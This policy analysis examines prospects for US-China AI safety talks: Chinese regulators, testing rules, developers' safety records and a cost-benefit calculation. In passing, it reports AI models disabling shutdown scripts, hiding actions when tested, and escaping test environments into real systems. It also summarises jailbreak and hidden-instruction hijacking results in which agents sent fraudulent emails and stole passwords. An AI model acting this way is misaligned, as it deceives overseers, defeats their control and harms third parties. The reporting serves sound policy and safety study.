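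Yuyuantantian was much harsher on August 30, three weeks before the New York talks. Under the title "Anthropic Has Contracted the American Disease", it asked how a company that believed it was saving humanity had come to stand for surveillance and hegemony. Bloomberg reports that the post set two conditions:

- Before any "substantive" talks, the United States must prove that its AI companies are subject to the same rules on safety, disclosure and audits.
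- The countries taking part must jointly draw a clear line between genuine security threats and mere technological competition.

Washington would have had trouble meeting the first condition. According to Geopolitechs, Bessent said in May that everything American developers had done with the government on safety was voluntary. Trump has since promised to block strong regulation. But the demand isn't unreasonable, because a Chinese developer that has to delay a model for a safety test will want to know that its American competitors have to do the same, and American companies make a similar argument about Chinese ones.

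The second condition addresses Chen's fear of a trap. If the two sides had agreed in advance which abilities are dangerous, Washington couldn't call every good Chinese model a threat. The Center for American Progress wanted a similar definition for nearly the opposite reason, as a basis for slowing down. Much would depend on where the two sides drew the line. Beijing would probably want to count distillation and open-weight models as ordinary competition, while many Americans would call both security problems.

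He Lifeng met Bessent in New York 21 days after the post, with no public sign that Washington had satisfied either condition. The post may have been only an opening bid, or Beijing may not have considered the New York meeting substantive, which would fit the modest texts that followed. Anyone who took the post as a decision would have wrongly expected the meeting to fail. The post is more useful for predicting what Chinese negotiators will argue if the talks turn to testing or limits.

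### Which institutions have a stake

Chinese ministries don't criticize each other in public, so their positions have to be inferred from what they do. The last column of this table is mostly inference.

| Institution | Public record on the talks | What it probably wants |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign Ministry | Led the Chinese side in Geneva, promotes the UN as the main channel | Steady relations, a larger role in global rules |
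| Commerce Ministry | Speaks for the 2026 talks, opposes American sanctions on AI companies | Looser controls, protection for exporters |
| Industry ministry and internet regulator | Supported the Geneva delegation | Authority over technical standards and content |
| Ministry of State Security | No known statement, but CICIR supports cooperation | Knowledge of American models, freedom to spy |
| Military | Calls for humans to control weapons | AI weapons as good as America's, crises it can control |
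| Companies | Heads of DeepSeek and Zhipu speak publicly about safety | Chips, customers abroad, freedom to publish models |

The best-documented change is the move from the Foreign Ministry to the trade negotiators. On September 24 the Commerce Ministry said follow-up work would continue within the trade talks, Global Times reports. Four days later Guo, at the Foreign Ministry, spoke of an "inter-governmental dialogue on AI and other channels" and didn't mention trade. Each ministry may have described its own part of the same arrangement. But if they disagree about who is in charge, that could help explain why nobody had announced who would answer China's end of the incident channel.

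Beijing may not have planned the move. Bloomberg reports that in July Chinese officials were still trying to find out what the Americans wanted to discuss, partly to decide whom to send. Trump had chosen his Treasury secretary, Bessent, whose counterpart on trade was already He. Xiao complains that Beijing has let Washington set much of the agenda, and the choice of delegates seems to be an example.

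The Foreign Ministry has tried to keep other disputes out of the presidents' meetings. On November 16 a reporter asked whether an American agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains would affect the coming summit in Shenzhen. Spokeswoman Mao Ning criticized exclusive "small circles" but said only that the two sides were in touch about the summit, according to 中国新闻网 (2026).

The military's role is the hardest to see. Geopolitechs doesn't list the Defense Ministry among the agencies that took part in Geneva. An agreement about AI in military decisions would mean little without the people who buy and use the weapons, and they may not be keen on one. A Chinese writer says in China-US Focus that neither country is willing to look weak in military AI, so each treats the other's new weapons as pressure to build more.

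Companies' interests also differ. All of them would benefit from better chips, but limits on publishing would hurt a company known for its open-weight models more than one that sells AI to factories. The security services have mixed interests too. They need to protect Chinese networks from models like Mythos, but such models would also make hacking easier, and American prosecutors have accused people working with the Ministry of State Security of extensive hacking.

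### How the Chinese and American debates compare

Sceptics in both countries believe the other side wants AI agreements to help it win. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that China wants controls because it is behind and could catch up by cheating while the United States, which obeys its treaties, slowed down. Chen thinks the United States wants controls to make its lead over China permanent.

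Either could be right, depending on the agreement. Suppose Chinese models trail American ones by eight months. If both countries paused development on the same day, the gap would stay at eight months, which is what Chen fears. If both instead agreed to a permanent limit on capability, American developers would reach it first and have to stop there. Chinese developers would reach it about eight months later, closing the gap even if neither side cheated. Chen lists capability limits among the ways to hold latecomers back, but a limit that applied equally to everyone would help China catch up.

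Both countries also have critics of the comparison with nuclear weapons. Dodge and Hochberg call it a category error, because nobody can count and cap a technology that drafts both legal briefs and phishing emails. Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025), in *跨越核技术类比陷阱*, agree that AI differs too much from nuclear technology for the analogy to work. They add that treating China and the United States as a new Soviet Union and America leaves out every other country. But Dodge and Hochberg conclude that Washington should deny China technology, while Su and Jia want a form of global cooperation that suits AI better.

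Some of the Chinese defense experts in CSET's review worried about technology leaking to the United States, just as American hawks worry about it leaking to China.

Other arguments appear mainly in one country. American opponents think meeting Chinese officials gives Beijing prestige, while Chinese writers show little concern that talks flatter Washington. Some Americans fear that talks will lead to regulation at home, but this fear has less force in China, where developers already face compulsory rules. In China, People's Daily Online and Cai want poorer countries to have a say in AI rules, a goal that American advocates of talks seldom mention. Chinese advocates also suggest gentler subjects. Xiao thinks the two governments could most easily show goodwill by working together to protect children and help workers adapt, and Sun would add climate change and public health. American advocates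 such as Singer would rather discuss extreme risks.

The most awkward difference between American and Chinese sceptics concerns inspections. American sceptics mainly fear secret cheating, so better verification would reassure at least some of them. Chinese sceptics mainly fear rules that favor America even when everyone obeys them. Stricter verification would make that fear worse if American experts designed the inspections and decided what counted as dangerous. Cai's insistence on reciprocity and Yuyuantantian's demand for a jointly drawn line suggest that Beijing would want to help write the tests before it let anyone use them on Chinese models.

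## How seriously do Chinese regulators and developers treat AI dangers?

China already makes companies test their AI models, so a test written jointly with the United States would become part of an existing system. Sheehan's "AI safety in parallel" depends on Chinese officials and engineers acting against AI's dangers on their own initiative. If they do, Americans can compare methods with them. A better test would probably go unused if they only give speeches about the dangers.

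### What companies must register and test

Since August 2023, any company offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion has had to register it, a rule that covers nearly every chatbot. The company tests its own model and sends the results to the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. Officials run their own checks before the CAC approves the service.

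A 2024 technical standard requires companies to prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk. The first group of risks is content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state. Other groups cover discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and violations of people's rights. The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set that it ought to answer, so a company can't pass with a model that refuses everything. The 31 risks don't include helping someone make a pathogen or escaping a developer's control.

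Sheehan writes that the early rules were meant to stop AI from disrupting China's existing controls on information. Regulators have since used the same tools to require labels on AI-generated content and restrict companion chatbots, and they are starting to apply them to agents. They could presumably also add a test for dangerous biology without building a new system.

The timing of registration is a bigger problem for loss of control. The rules apply when a company offers a service to the public and exempt models it only develops or uses internally. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. A Chinese company could have the same kind of accident before the rules required it to register the model.

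Enforcement is also "selective and uneven", with regulators acting in bursts when the state or party tells them to, according to a 2025 report on Chinese AI safety cited in *Local detours on a narrow path*, an essay on how AI treaties might fail.

### Loss of control in official guidance

Chinese officials write much more about extreme risks in guidance than in binding rules. The main guidance document is the AI Safety Governance Framework, published by TC260, a national standards committee that works under the CAC's guidance. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) compares the first two versions, and SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* describes the risk levels in the second. The newest version is *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026).

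| Version | What it added about extreme risks |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2024 | Future AI might gather resources, copy itself, seek power and compete with humans for control |
| 2.0, September 2025 | A sudden leap in intelligence might come first; a principle of "preventing loss of control"; five levels of risk |
| 3.0, September 2026 | AI has begun to improve itself; models may deceive testers; agents may launch cyberattacks that nobody ordered |

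The latest version is much more concrete. It describes models that disabled a shutdown script, hid what they had done when they noticed they were being tested, and broke out of a test environment into real systems to get a better score. The last is almost certainly the Hugging Face incident, which OpenAI had disclosed eight weeks earlier. Chinese officials were evidently following at least the American failures.

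TC260 also concedes that users can remove an open model's safeguards and that its developer can't repair every copy. This is good evidence of real concern, because Chinese companies depend on open release and the committee had little to gain by saying it. Companies also helped write the framework, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). But the framework makes promoting innovation the first priority, and it lists countries that use export controls to cut off chips among the security risks, so American delegates who ask about it will probably hear about export controls too.

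None of the versions is binding. Carnegie Endowment (2025) thought the second might preview future standards and possibly regulations. Wen Yuheng, a Chinese law professor interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), expects regulators to use the third as a benchmark. So far the guidance has produced few firm obligations. According to *AI Safety in China #23*, a newsletter issue from the Beijing AI safety organization Concordia AI, a revised cybersecurity law added a clause on AI but no new requirements, and new guidelines on AI emergencies mentioned frontier risks only briefly.

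The CAC's guidelines on agents, issued with other agencies in May 2026, go further. The Straits Times reports that developers have to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behavior by agents, and that users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. But the requirement to improve doesn't set a minimum standard that a company could fail to meet.

Chinese officials worry about some AI dangers more than others. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon. That ranking predates the incidents of July 2026. Biological misuse has received less attention than political content, although the 2025 framework warned about AI spreading knowledge of biological weapons. Cyberattacks worry officials more, partly because of American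 models. The day before TC260 released its latest framework, State Security Minister Chen Yixin wrote that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could endanger China's critical infrastructure. Fear of American hacking gives Beijing a reason to strengthen its own networks, but not necessarily to restrain Chinese developers.

### Xi's speech in Shanghai

On July 17, 2026, Xi gave the opening speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, his first in-person appearance there. He said that AI was advancing at a staggering speed and that measures to prevent loss of control had to keep improving. He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and an emergency response system.

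Chinese leaders have long said that AI should be "controllable", a word that can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for Chinese technology. In DigiChina's *Forum*, Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS describes a statement by Xi Jinping as his first known warning specifically about loss of control of AI, but she isn't sure he meant what Western researchers mean by it. An essay in the party's main theory journal the day before Xi's statement had used human control more broadly, to include preserving people's own judgment.

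Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, attributes the change to the progress of Chinese models. In Lu's account, officials treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant concern while Chinese models lagged, and leaders mentioned safety near the end of their speeches, if at all. They began to take it more seriously as Chinese models approached the frontier. Lu adds that a country with competitive models has more reason to look responsible to foreign customers.

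If Lu is right, McGuire's plan to widen the capability gap has a drawback he doesn't account for. A China two years behind might fear American AI more, but it would have less reason to worry about losing control of its own.

Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China expects Xi's speech to lead to more testing before release and stricter limits on what companies can publish, although he also reaffirmed his support for open source. Chinese officials and companies take direction from such speeches. In August a Foreign Ministry official told a UN meeting that China was speeding up research on broader AI legislation, and the new framework followed in September.

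Other people at the conference saw little change. According to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), although Paul Triolo heard a leading safety researcher joke that Xi's safety remarks "could have been written by me", contacts close to Chinese regulators told Alvin Wang Graylin that in practice "safety" still meant security and control of information. Graylin concluded that proposals about loss of control were unlikely to get far with Beijing, and that proposals to stop criminals and terrorists, the subject Bessent wants to discuss, had better prospects.

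### The China AI Safety and Development Association

Britain and the United States have government institutes that test new models. China's nearest equivalent is the China AI Safety and Development Association, founded in 2025, whose leaders include Xue Lan, Zeng Yi and Andrew Yao. It is a network of existing universities and institutes, and has mainly represented them in discussions with foreigners.

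Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reports that the association hosted the Shanghai conference's first main session on AI safety in July 2025, where the head of a state-affiliated think tank warned about chemical, biological and nuclear misuse. The association also promotes voluntary commitments by companies, but it can't order a company to test a model or delay a release. Americans who meet its leaders will probably find them well informed and worried, but would still need to reach the CAC to change a rule.

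### What Chinese developers do

Chinese developers have not kept all the safety promises they signed. In Seoul in May 2024, companies including Zhipu (Z.ai) promised to publish plans for handling severe risks from their models. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments by October 2025, though it also calls compliance elsewhere patchy.

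In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a separate set of commitments organized by CAICT, a government think tank. Companies renewed these commitments in July 2025, with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks, but DeepSeek did not take part. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that another 13 companies have signed commitments on the safety of agents.

The Future of Life Institute graded eight developers on safety in December 2025:

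| Developer | Country | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI | United States | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | United States, Britain | C |
| xAI, Meta | United States | D |
| Z.ai, DeepSeek | China | D |
| Alibaba | China | D− |

The grades depend heavily on what companies publish. Chinese companies report some of their tests privately to regulators, so the index may underrate them. The institute behind the index wants superintelligence banned, and few companies would do well by its standards. Still, the grades suggest that the main divide is between three leading Western developers and everyone else.

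The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory is the main Chinese exception. In July 2025 it published a risk management framework with Concordia AI. Under the framework, evaluators consider where people will use a model, who might misuse it and which of its abilities would make harm possible. The framework then sets "red lines" that no model should cross and "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings.

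The laboratory tested recent models against these lines and published the results that month:

- No model crossed a red line.
- None reached a yellow line for hacking or for uncontrolled AI research.
- Most reached one for persuading and manipulating people.
- For biology and chemistry, the laboratory couldn't rule out that most had reached one.

These results are now old. Concordia AI, which runs its own monitor of frontier models, reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated, and in August that its measures of risk had risen severalfold, according to its headlines on the page *AI Safety in China*. The Shanghai laboratory's work shows that China has people who can run serious tests, but DeepSeek and Moonshot don't have to use the laboratory's framework.

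Companies became somewhat more cautious in the second half of 2026. Zhipu delayed publishing the weights of its new model, GLM-5.3, because of the cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. By October ByteDance had a new safety department and Moonshot had acted to curb the use of Kimi for offensive hacking, Concordia AI reports.

Zhipu's delay is better evidence than a signature, because a company known for open models gives something up by waiting. But Zhipu was also working hard to improve the ability that made the delay necessary. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Chinese developers were tuning open-weight models for cybersecurity while some American companies slowed their releases. Zhipu says its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, so it could argue, much as Anthropic did about Mythos, that defenders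 benefit.

Most Chinese developers Graylin met treated safety as obeying the rules, and already found the rules burdensome. Several argued that American chip controls reduce safety because companies short of computing power cut corners on testing. This is probably true to some extent, but the argument is also convenient for people who want chips, and testing a model usually takes far less computing power than training it.

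### What outside testers found

The best public measurements come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department. CAISI evaluated three DeepSeek models in September 2025, using 19 sets of tests. It evaluated Zhipu's GLM-5.2 in July 2026 (*Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2*, 2026). Later that month, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

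| Chinese model | American models used for comparison | Result for safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Claude Opus 4 | Complied with 94% of openly malicious requests after a common trick for getting around safeguards, against 8% for the American models |
| GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 and three versions of Claude Opus | Refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models |
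| Kimi K3 | The most capable American models, with some safeguards switched off | Attempted to write attack code and break into simulated networks |

CAISI also tested whether outsiders could hijack an agent by hiding instructions in the material it was working on. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than those built on the American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails and stole passwords.

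CAISI isn't a neutral judge. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the DeepSeek results as proof that "American AI dominates". CAISI also ran downloadable copies of the models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, so the results leave out any filters in DeepSeek's own service. DeepSeek's paper on R1 rates the model's safety as moderate by itself and much better with the company's filters. But a criminal who downloads the model can leave the filters off. Chinese testers have found similar weaknesses. The think tank that ranked loss of control fairly low also found that most of the coding models it tested lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks.

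GLM-5.2 did much better than DeepSeek's models. None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it, and it usually refused malicious hacking requests even when testers tried known tricks. But it refused none of ten tasks that involved building a working attack without an openly malicious purpose. It was also more cautious about biology than other Chinese models. The evaluations show that a Chinese developer can build fairly good safeguards, but they don't prove a trend, because they covered different companies and used different tests.

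The Kimi K3 evaluation mainly measured ability. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 got through 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. When testers gave it 41 flaws in Chrome's software, it never gained full control of the target, while the American models did so in 20 cases on average. Because the testers had switched off some American safeguards, these figures don't show how much help the public versions would give. A weaker model that cooperates might well help a criminal more than a stronger one that refuses.

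Even good refusal scores offer limited protection once a model's weights are public. Britain's institute sees "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse" in the growing hacking abilities of open models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. What a developer chooses to release is therefore better evidence of its caution than how its model scores on refusals. By June 2026, at least seven Chinese developers were releasing strong open-weight models, according to *Red Lines* (2026), an American national security assessment.

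### How much weight the promising signals deserve

MIRI, a Californian research institute that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, compiled the most optimistic summary of China's record in July 2026. The summary's 12 entries include Xi's speech and a 2025 warning by Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang that reckless competition between countries could become a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that everyone ignores.

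Nearly all the entries are statements, signatures or diplomatic agreements. The main exception is the founding of the China AI Safety and Development Association. Zeng Yi appears in four of the 12 entries, and he was worried about extinction long before Chinese officials were. No entry describes a regulator stopping a model because it might help make a weapon or escape control.

Chinese leaders' statements about loss of control still have some value, since they could have said nothing or dismissed the risk, as Global Times columnists do. Officials and scientists who want stricter tests can also quote them. But the statements only suggest what Beijing might do, and its actions so far, which are stronger evidence, are less impressive. China has compulsory tests aimed mostly at speech, detailed but voluntary guidance, and a few companies that have recently become more careful.

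China's new export controls on AI could become the first costly restriction. In July, Chinese authorities were considering limits on foreign access to advanced models, and by late October there were new controls, which Concordia AI said would not end open-weight releases. Arcesati had warned that such limits might reflect worry about losing technology to foreigners, not about safety. A rule that kept a dangerous model from foreigners but let Chinese companies use it freely would fit her suspicion, though it could still keep the model from some criminals.

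### American practice by the same standard

American companies face fewer compulsory tests than Chinese ones. A June 2026 executive order began to set up classified evaluations of models' hacking abilities, but participation is voluntary, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. A few states have passed frontier safety laws, which Trump opposes. Beijing would look more serious about regulation than Washington if judged by speeches alone.

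The American government has done more about particular models, though. In June, it restricted new models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Expert Insights' *New Chinese Open-Weight AI Model On Par With Mythos* points out that Zhipu let anyone download GLM-5.2 that same month. The American restrictions were partly meant to keep the models from China, so Washington's motives were as mixed as Beijing's may be now.

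The leading American companies also publish far more about dangerous abilities than Chinese ones do, but OpenAI and Anthropic still lost track of their own models in 2026. In a similar lapse, Moonshot's model escaped a British test environment, according to The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026).

Chinese regulators can compel every public chatbot to pass a test, a power American regulators lack, but the United States has more people who know how to test for the worst dangers. Bringing the two groups together will take some work because responsibility for AI is divided in both countries. Asia Society lists nine American agencies and offices with some role in governing frontier AI, none clearly in charge of evaluating models, and describes a similar problem in China, where the internet regulator, several ministries and the military all have a stake.

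## Which disagreements of fact and value divide the two camps?

Five questions of fact and one of values could change a fair-minded person's conclusion about whether to hold talks. Much of what Americans argue about wouldn't change anyone's mind. For example, Xi may gain some prestige from talks, but few people would give up a useful precaution against catastrophe for that reason.

| Question | What advocates assume | What opponents assume | What would help settle it |
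|---|---|---|---|
| How likely is a disaster that hits both countries, and how soon? | Likely enough to prepare for now | Unlikely, distant, or manageable without China | More escapes like July's, and how quickly developers notice them |
| How long will an American lead last, and what does it buy? | Months, and only limited safety | Long enough to decide who dominates, if Washington protects it | Regular comparisons of the best models, including unreleased ones |
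| Do talks change what China does? | Somewhat, even without trust | Hardly, at least until China is further behind | A Chinese rule, test or delayed release that began with something officials learned at a meeting |
| Can delegates avoid leaking technology? | Yes, if they choose subjects carefully | Only by saying nothing useful | Trials at home of the material they plan to share |
| Do pressure and talks help or spoil each other? | They can coexist if officials keep them apart | Pressure has to come first, or talks will weaken it | What Beijing offers after Washington tightens controls, and after it loosens them |
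| How bad is a world led by Beijing, compared with a shared catastrophe? | Bad, but people could recover from it | Close to the worst outcome | No evidence alone, though it can show how China would use its power |

Few people side entirely with one camp. McGuire agrees with advocates that a terrorist with a dangerous model could devastate both countries, and with opponents that Beijing won't keep a serious agreement.

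### How likely is a disaster?

The most detailed estimates come from Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey of AI experts, superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) and members of the public in May and June 2026. One question was about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert's answer depended heavily on how fast AI progresses:

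| AI progress up to 2030 | Chance by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Two people who agree about how dangerous each kind of AI would be can still give risk estimates for 2050 that differ by a factor of five if they disagree about how soon each kind will arrive.

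The experts thought smaller disasters were much more likely. The median expert put the chance that AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050 at 62%, compared with 35% for the public. The experts' answers about timing imply a chance of roughly 31% by 2035. Forecasters most often expected errors in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks. They ranked deliberate weaponization lower. It is closer to Bessent's worry about non-state actors, though criminals could also be behind some of the cyberattacks. The experts answered before the Hugging Face incident, so some might give higher figures now.

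*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, found that one group saw AI as a controllable tool and another saw it as an agent that people might not be able to control. Only 21% of the experts had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that advanced AI systems with different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as preserving themselves. Unfamiliarity with such ideas may explain part of the disagreement, which could then shrink as more experts learn about them. But someone who sees AI as a tool can still fear that terrorists will misuse it, so this split matters more for talks about loss of control than for talks about misuse.

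### How long will the lead last?

Experts are further apart on who will be able to build frontier models. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) surveyed foreign policy specialists between April and June 2026 and received 362 responses. Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* reports that 46% expected only two or three countries or companies to be able to build these models in 2035, while 54% expected the ability to spread to dozens. Only 10% chose a figure near the middle of the scale. Their companion article, *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, suggests that the groups disagree about whether better models will keep requiring enormous computing power.

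People disagree about how many countries and groups can build frontier models, but neither answer clearly favors either camp. If dozens can, a lead over China will protect Americans from only one of them, and an agreement with China will cover only some of the dangerous models. If only two or three can, both the lead and the agreement are worth more.

The sample also skewed toward North Americans and older people. About 84% of those who described themselves lived in North America and 3% in East Asia, and 41% were 65 or older. Answers differed by age, with 61% of respondents aged 35 to 49 expecting the ability to stay concentrated, compared with 32% of the oldest group.

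In another survey, on national power in general, most of about 450 geopolitics experts expected the United States to have lost its position as the dominant power by 2036 (Semafor, *China set to supplant US in next decade, analysts predict*, 2026). The experts came from the Atlantic Council's own network (Atlantic Council, *Global Foresight 2036*, 2026). Someone who shares their view might think that losing the AI lead would only speed up a decline that is coming anyway, or that AI is the one thing that could prevent that decline.

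### Do talks change what China does?

McGuire and the Center for American Progress both expect Beijing to follow its own interests, but they disagree about what those are. McGuire thinks Chinese leaders mainly want to catch up. The Center for American Progress thinks they mainly want to stay in power, and that a rogue AI could threaten the Communist Party's rule by causing chaos across the country. It also suspects Chinese leaders worry more about an American company rushing out a model than about their own developers. If that is right, Beijing has a strong reason to ask how American companies contain their models, but a weaker reason to restrain its own developers.

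Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who now runs Georgetown University's CSET, thinks Americans can influence China by honestly showing what they have observed and how they are responding. One test would be whether Chinese regulators, after a detailed briefing on the Hugging Face incident, extend their rules to models that companies use only internally, which the current rules exempt. Zhipu's decision to delay GLM-5.3 would also have been good evidence for her view if anyone could trace it to a conversation with Americans.

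CFR's respondents thought an agreement between the United States and China was the most likely route to binding global rules, although Brandt and Segal call this "a dim prospect". *Forecasting AI Futures*, a page on the public forecasting site Metaculus, gives the chance that both countries will have joined a treaty controlling or monitoring AI development as 16% by 2030 and 25% by 2035. These figures are weak evidence about more modest talks, which could improve Chinese testing without leading to a treaty.

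The survey's questionnaire, CFR's *AI and the Next Global Order*, has questions on who would drive a treaty and whether military AI makes war more likely, but none on whether talks change Chinese practice or leak technology. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) proposes surveying AI experts in both countries about which risks they believe in and which remedies look promising. It predicts mostly contradictory answers, with perhaps some unexpected agreement. Such a survey would help in judging how likely disaster is, but AI researchers have no special knowledge of whether Chinese officials act on what they hear.

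*Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2024) describes a better approach to that question. In its project, professional forecasters estimate whether particular confidence-building measures would succeed, starting with the United States and China. They could also estimate whether the incident channel would succeed, because the two governments could later check how quickly officials had answered test messages.

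The Jamestown Foundation's *Survey* provides slightly more direct evidence on Bessent's claim that the Chinese won't pause. Of 1,028 students at Peking and Tsinghua universities, 43% opposed a worldwide pause of at least six months in developing large AI systems, while 35% supported one. Student opinion at China's best universities is evidently divided, though students don't make policy.

### Can the two sides test their claims about leaks and pressure?

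Americans could test part of the argument about leaks without meeting anyone from China. A developer could give one of its teams only the material that delegates planned to share, then measure how much it helped the team improve a weaker model's dangerous abilities. A tiny improvement would support Sheehan, who is willing to share techniques that add much more safety than capability, while a large one would support RAND's preference for avoiding technical subjects. The trial couldn't show whether delegates would stick to the approved material.

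The claim that pressure will produce a Chinese offer is harder to test, because Washington loosened some chip rules in 2026 while tightening others. McGuire could say the tightening was too weak and too recent to count. To make the claim testable, he would have to say how large a gap should produce an offer, and how long it would have to last.

Ordinary Americans may see less conflict than specialists do between investing more in military AI and cooperating with China. In a June 2018 experiment described in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, most groups of respondents agreed with both about equally. That makes it easier to win public support for a policy that combines them, but it doesn't show how Beijing would react.

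### How bad would a world led by Beijing be?

This is a question of values, but the answer depends partly on what China would do with its power. McGuire thinks China's use of AI in cyberattacks and in military and intelligence operations may soon be the largest security threat to the United States and its allies. Advocates of talks can disagree with him without thinking well of Beijing. The Center for American Progress calls China the top exporter of surveillance equipment and other tools of repression, but still wants to discuss pacing with it.

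Americans' loss from Chinese leadership depends on how much better a world led by Washington would be, and that world might not stay free either. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert saw a roughly 25% chance that, if AI progress is rapid, two of the eight democracies among the ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040. The United States is one of the eight. The more seriously someone takes that possibility, the less they can assume that an American lead protects democracy. People in other countries would also judge the loss differently. Someone in Taiwan probably has more to fear from Chinese dominance than someone in Brazil.

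It also matters how long each outcome would last. Survivors could rebuild after a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity, and many dictatorships have fallen. But someone who thinks AI could help a government find every dissident and rule forever might reasonably consider permanent Chinese dominance worse than that disaster. It is much harder to argue that such dominance would be worse than human extinction.

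### An illustrative calculation

A simple sum shows how these disagreements fit together. It is an illustration, not an estimate. Talks pay if

p × r × L > q × D

where

- p is the chance of a shared disaster;
- r is the share of that chance that talks remove;
- L is the loss from the disaster;
- q is the added chance that talks cost America its lead;
- D is the loss if that happens.

Suppose p is 2%, r is 1%, L is 100, q is 0.1% and D is 20. The left side is 0.02 × 0.01 × 100 = 0.02, and the right side is 0.001 × 20 = 0.02. The two sides are equal, so changing any one figure determines which is larger.

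The 2% is between the experts' estimates for 2050 under slow and rapid progress. If L stands for the death of a tenth of humanity, and harm is proportional to the number of deaths, a D of 20 makes losing the lead as bad as about 165 million deaths. Many people would find that much too high, though someone who expects the lead to be lost permanently might not.

The table changes one figure at a time. The people in the last column make arguments that support changes in these directions, but they haven't proposed these numbers.

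| Change | Left side | Right side | Do talks pay? | Who in effect argues for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p rises to 5% | 0.05 | 0.02 | Yes | Center for American Progress |
| p falls to 0.2% | 0.002 | 0.02 | No | Chen Jing, who calls self-improving AI speculation |
| r rises to 5% | 0.10 | 0.02 | Yes | Sheehan |
| r falls to 0.1% | 0.002 | 0.02 | No | McGuire, until the gap widens |
| L rises to 1,000 | 0.20 | 0.02 | Yes | Brakel, who fears that everyone would die |
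| q rises to 1% | 0.02 | 0.20 | No | R Street, about binding limits |
| D rises to 100 | 0.02 | 0.10 | No | Aschenbrenner and Bessent |
| D falls to 5 | 0.02 | 0.005 | Yes | Fearon, who thinks nuclear forces could survive a rival's superintelligence |

Some people dispute two figures at once. De la Bruyère and Picarsic's predictions in Force Distance Times imply a low r and a high q. Mallaby thinks America's lead can't last whatever Washington does, so he believes talks can do little to reduce it.

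McGuire's plan depends on r rising later. On the experts' figures for rapid progress, about a fifth of the risk up to 2050 comes by 2030. Talks that removed 1% of the whole 5% risk would prevent 0.05 percentage points of it. An agreement that started in 2030 and removed 10% of the remaining 4% would prevent 0.4 points, or eight times as much. The main weakness of McGuire's plan is therefore still the doubtful assumption that a wider gap would make Beijing willing to sign. Waiting a few years is a smaller problem, especially as he would hold narrow talks in the meantime.

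Smaller disasters hardly affect the calculation. Even if an event from the survey's 62% category were a thousandth as bad as the catastrophe, which would overstate the harm of one that killed 50 people, the left side would be only about 0.0006. The case for talks that carry a real risk to the lead therefore depends on very large disasters.

### Why q depends on the kind of engagement

The incident channel poses very little risk to America's lead. If it had a one-in-a-million chance of ending that lead, the right side would be 0.00002, and the channel would be worthwhile if it removed just one part in 100,000 of the danger. Someone could therefore reject nearly all the advocates' other claims and still support the channel.

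The calculation is very different for a treaty. Metaculus puts the chance of one by 2030 at 16%. If talks account for half of that, and China would have a one-in-ten chance of overtaking America by cheating, then q is 0.16 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.8%, and the right side is 0.16. The treaty would have to remove the entire 2% risk of disaster to match that, since 0.08 × 0.02 × 100 is 0.16. If better verification cut the chance of successful cheating to one in a hundred, the treaty would have to remove only a tenth of the risk. R Street's fear of drift is therefore reasonable even if a treaty is unlikely, but how reasonable depends heavily on how well each side could detect cheating.

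### What the sum leaves out

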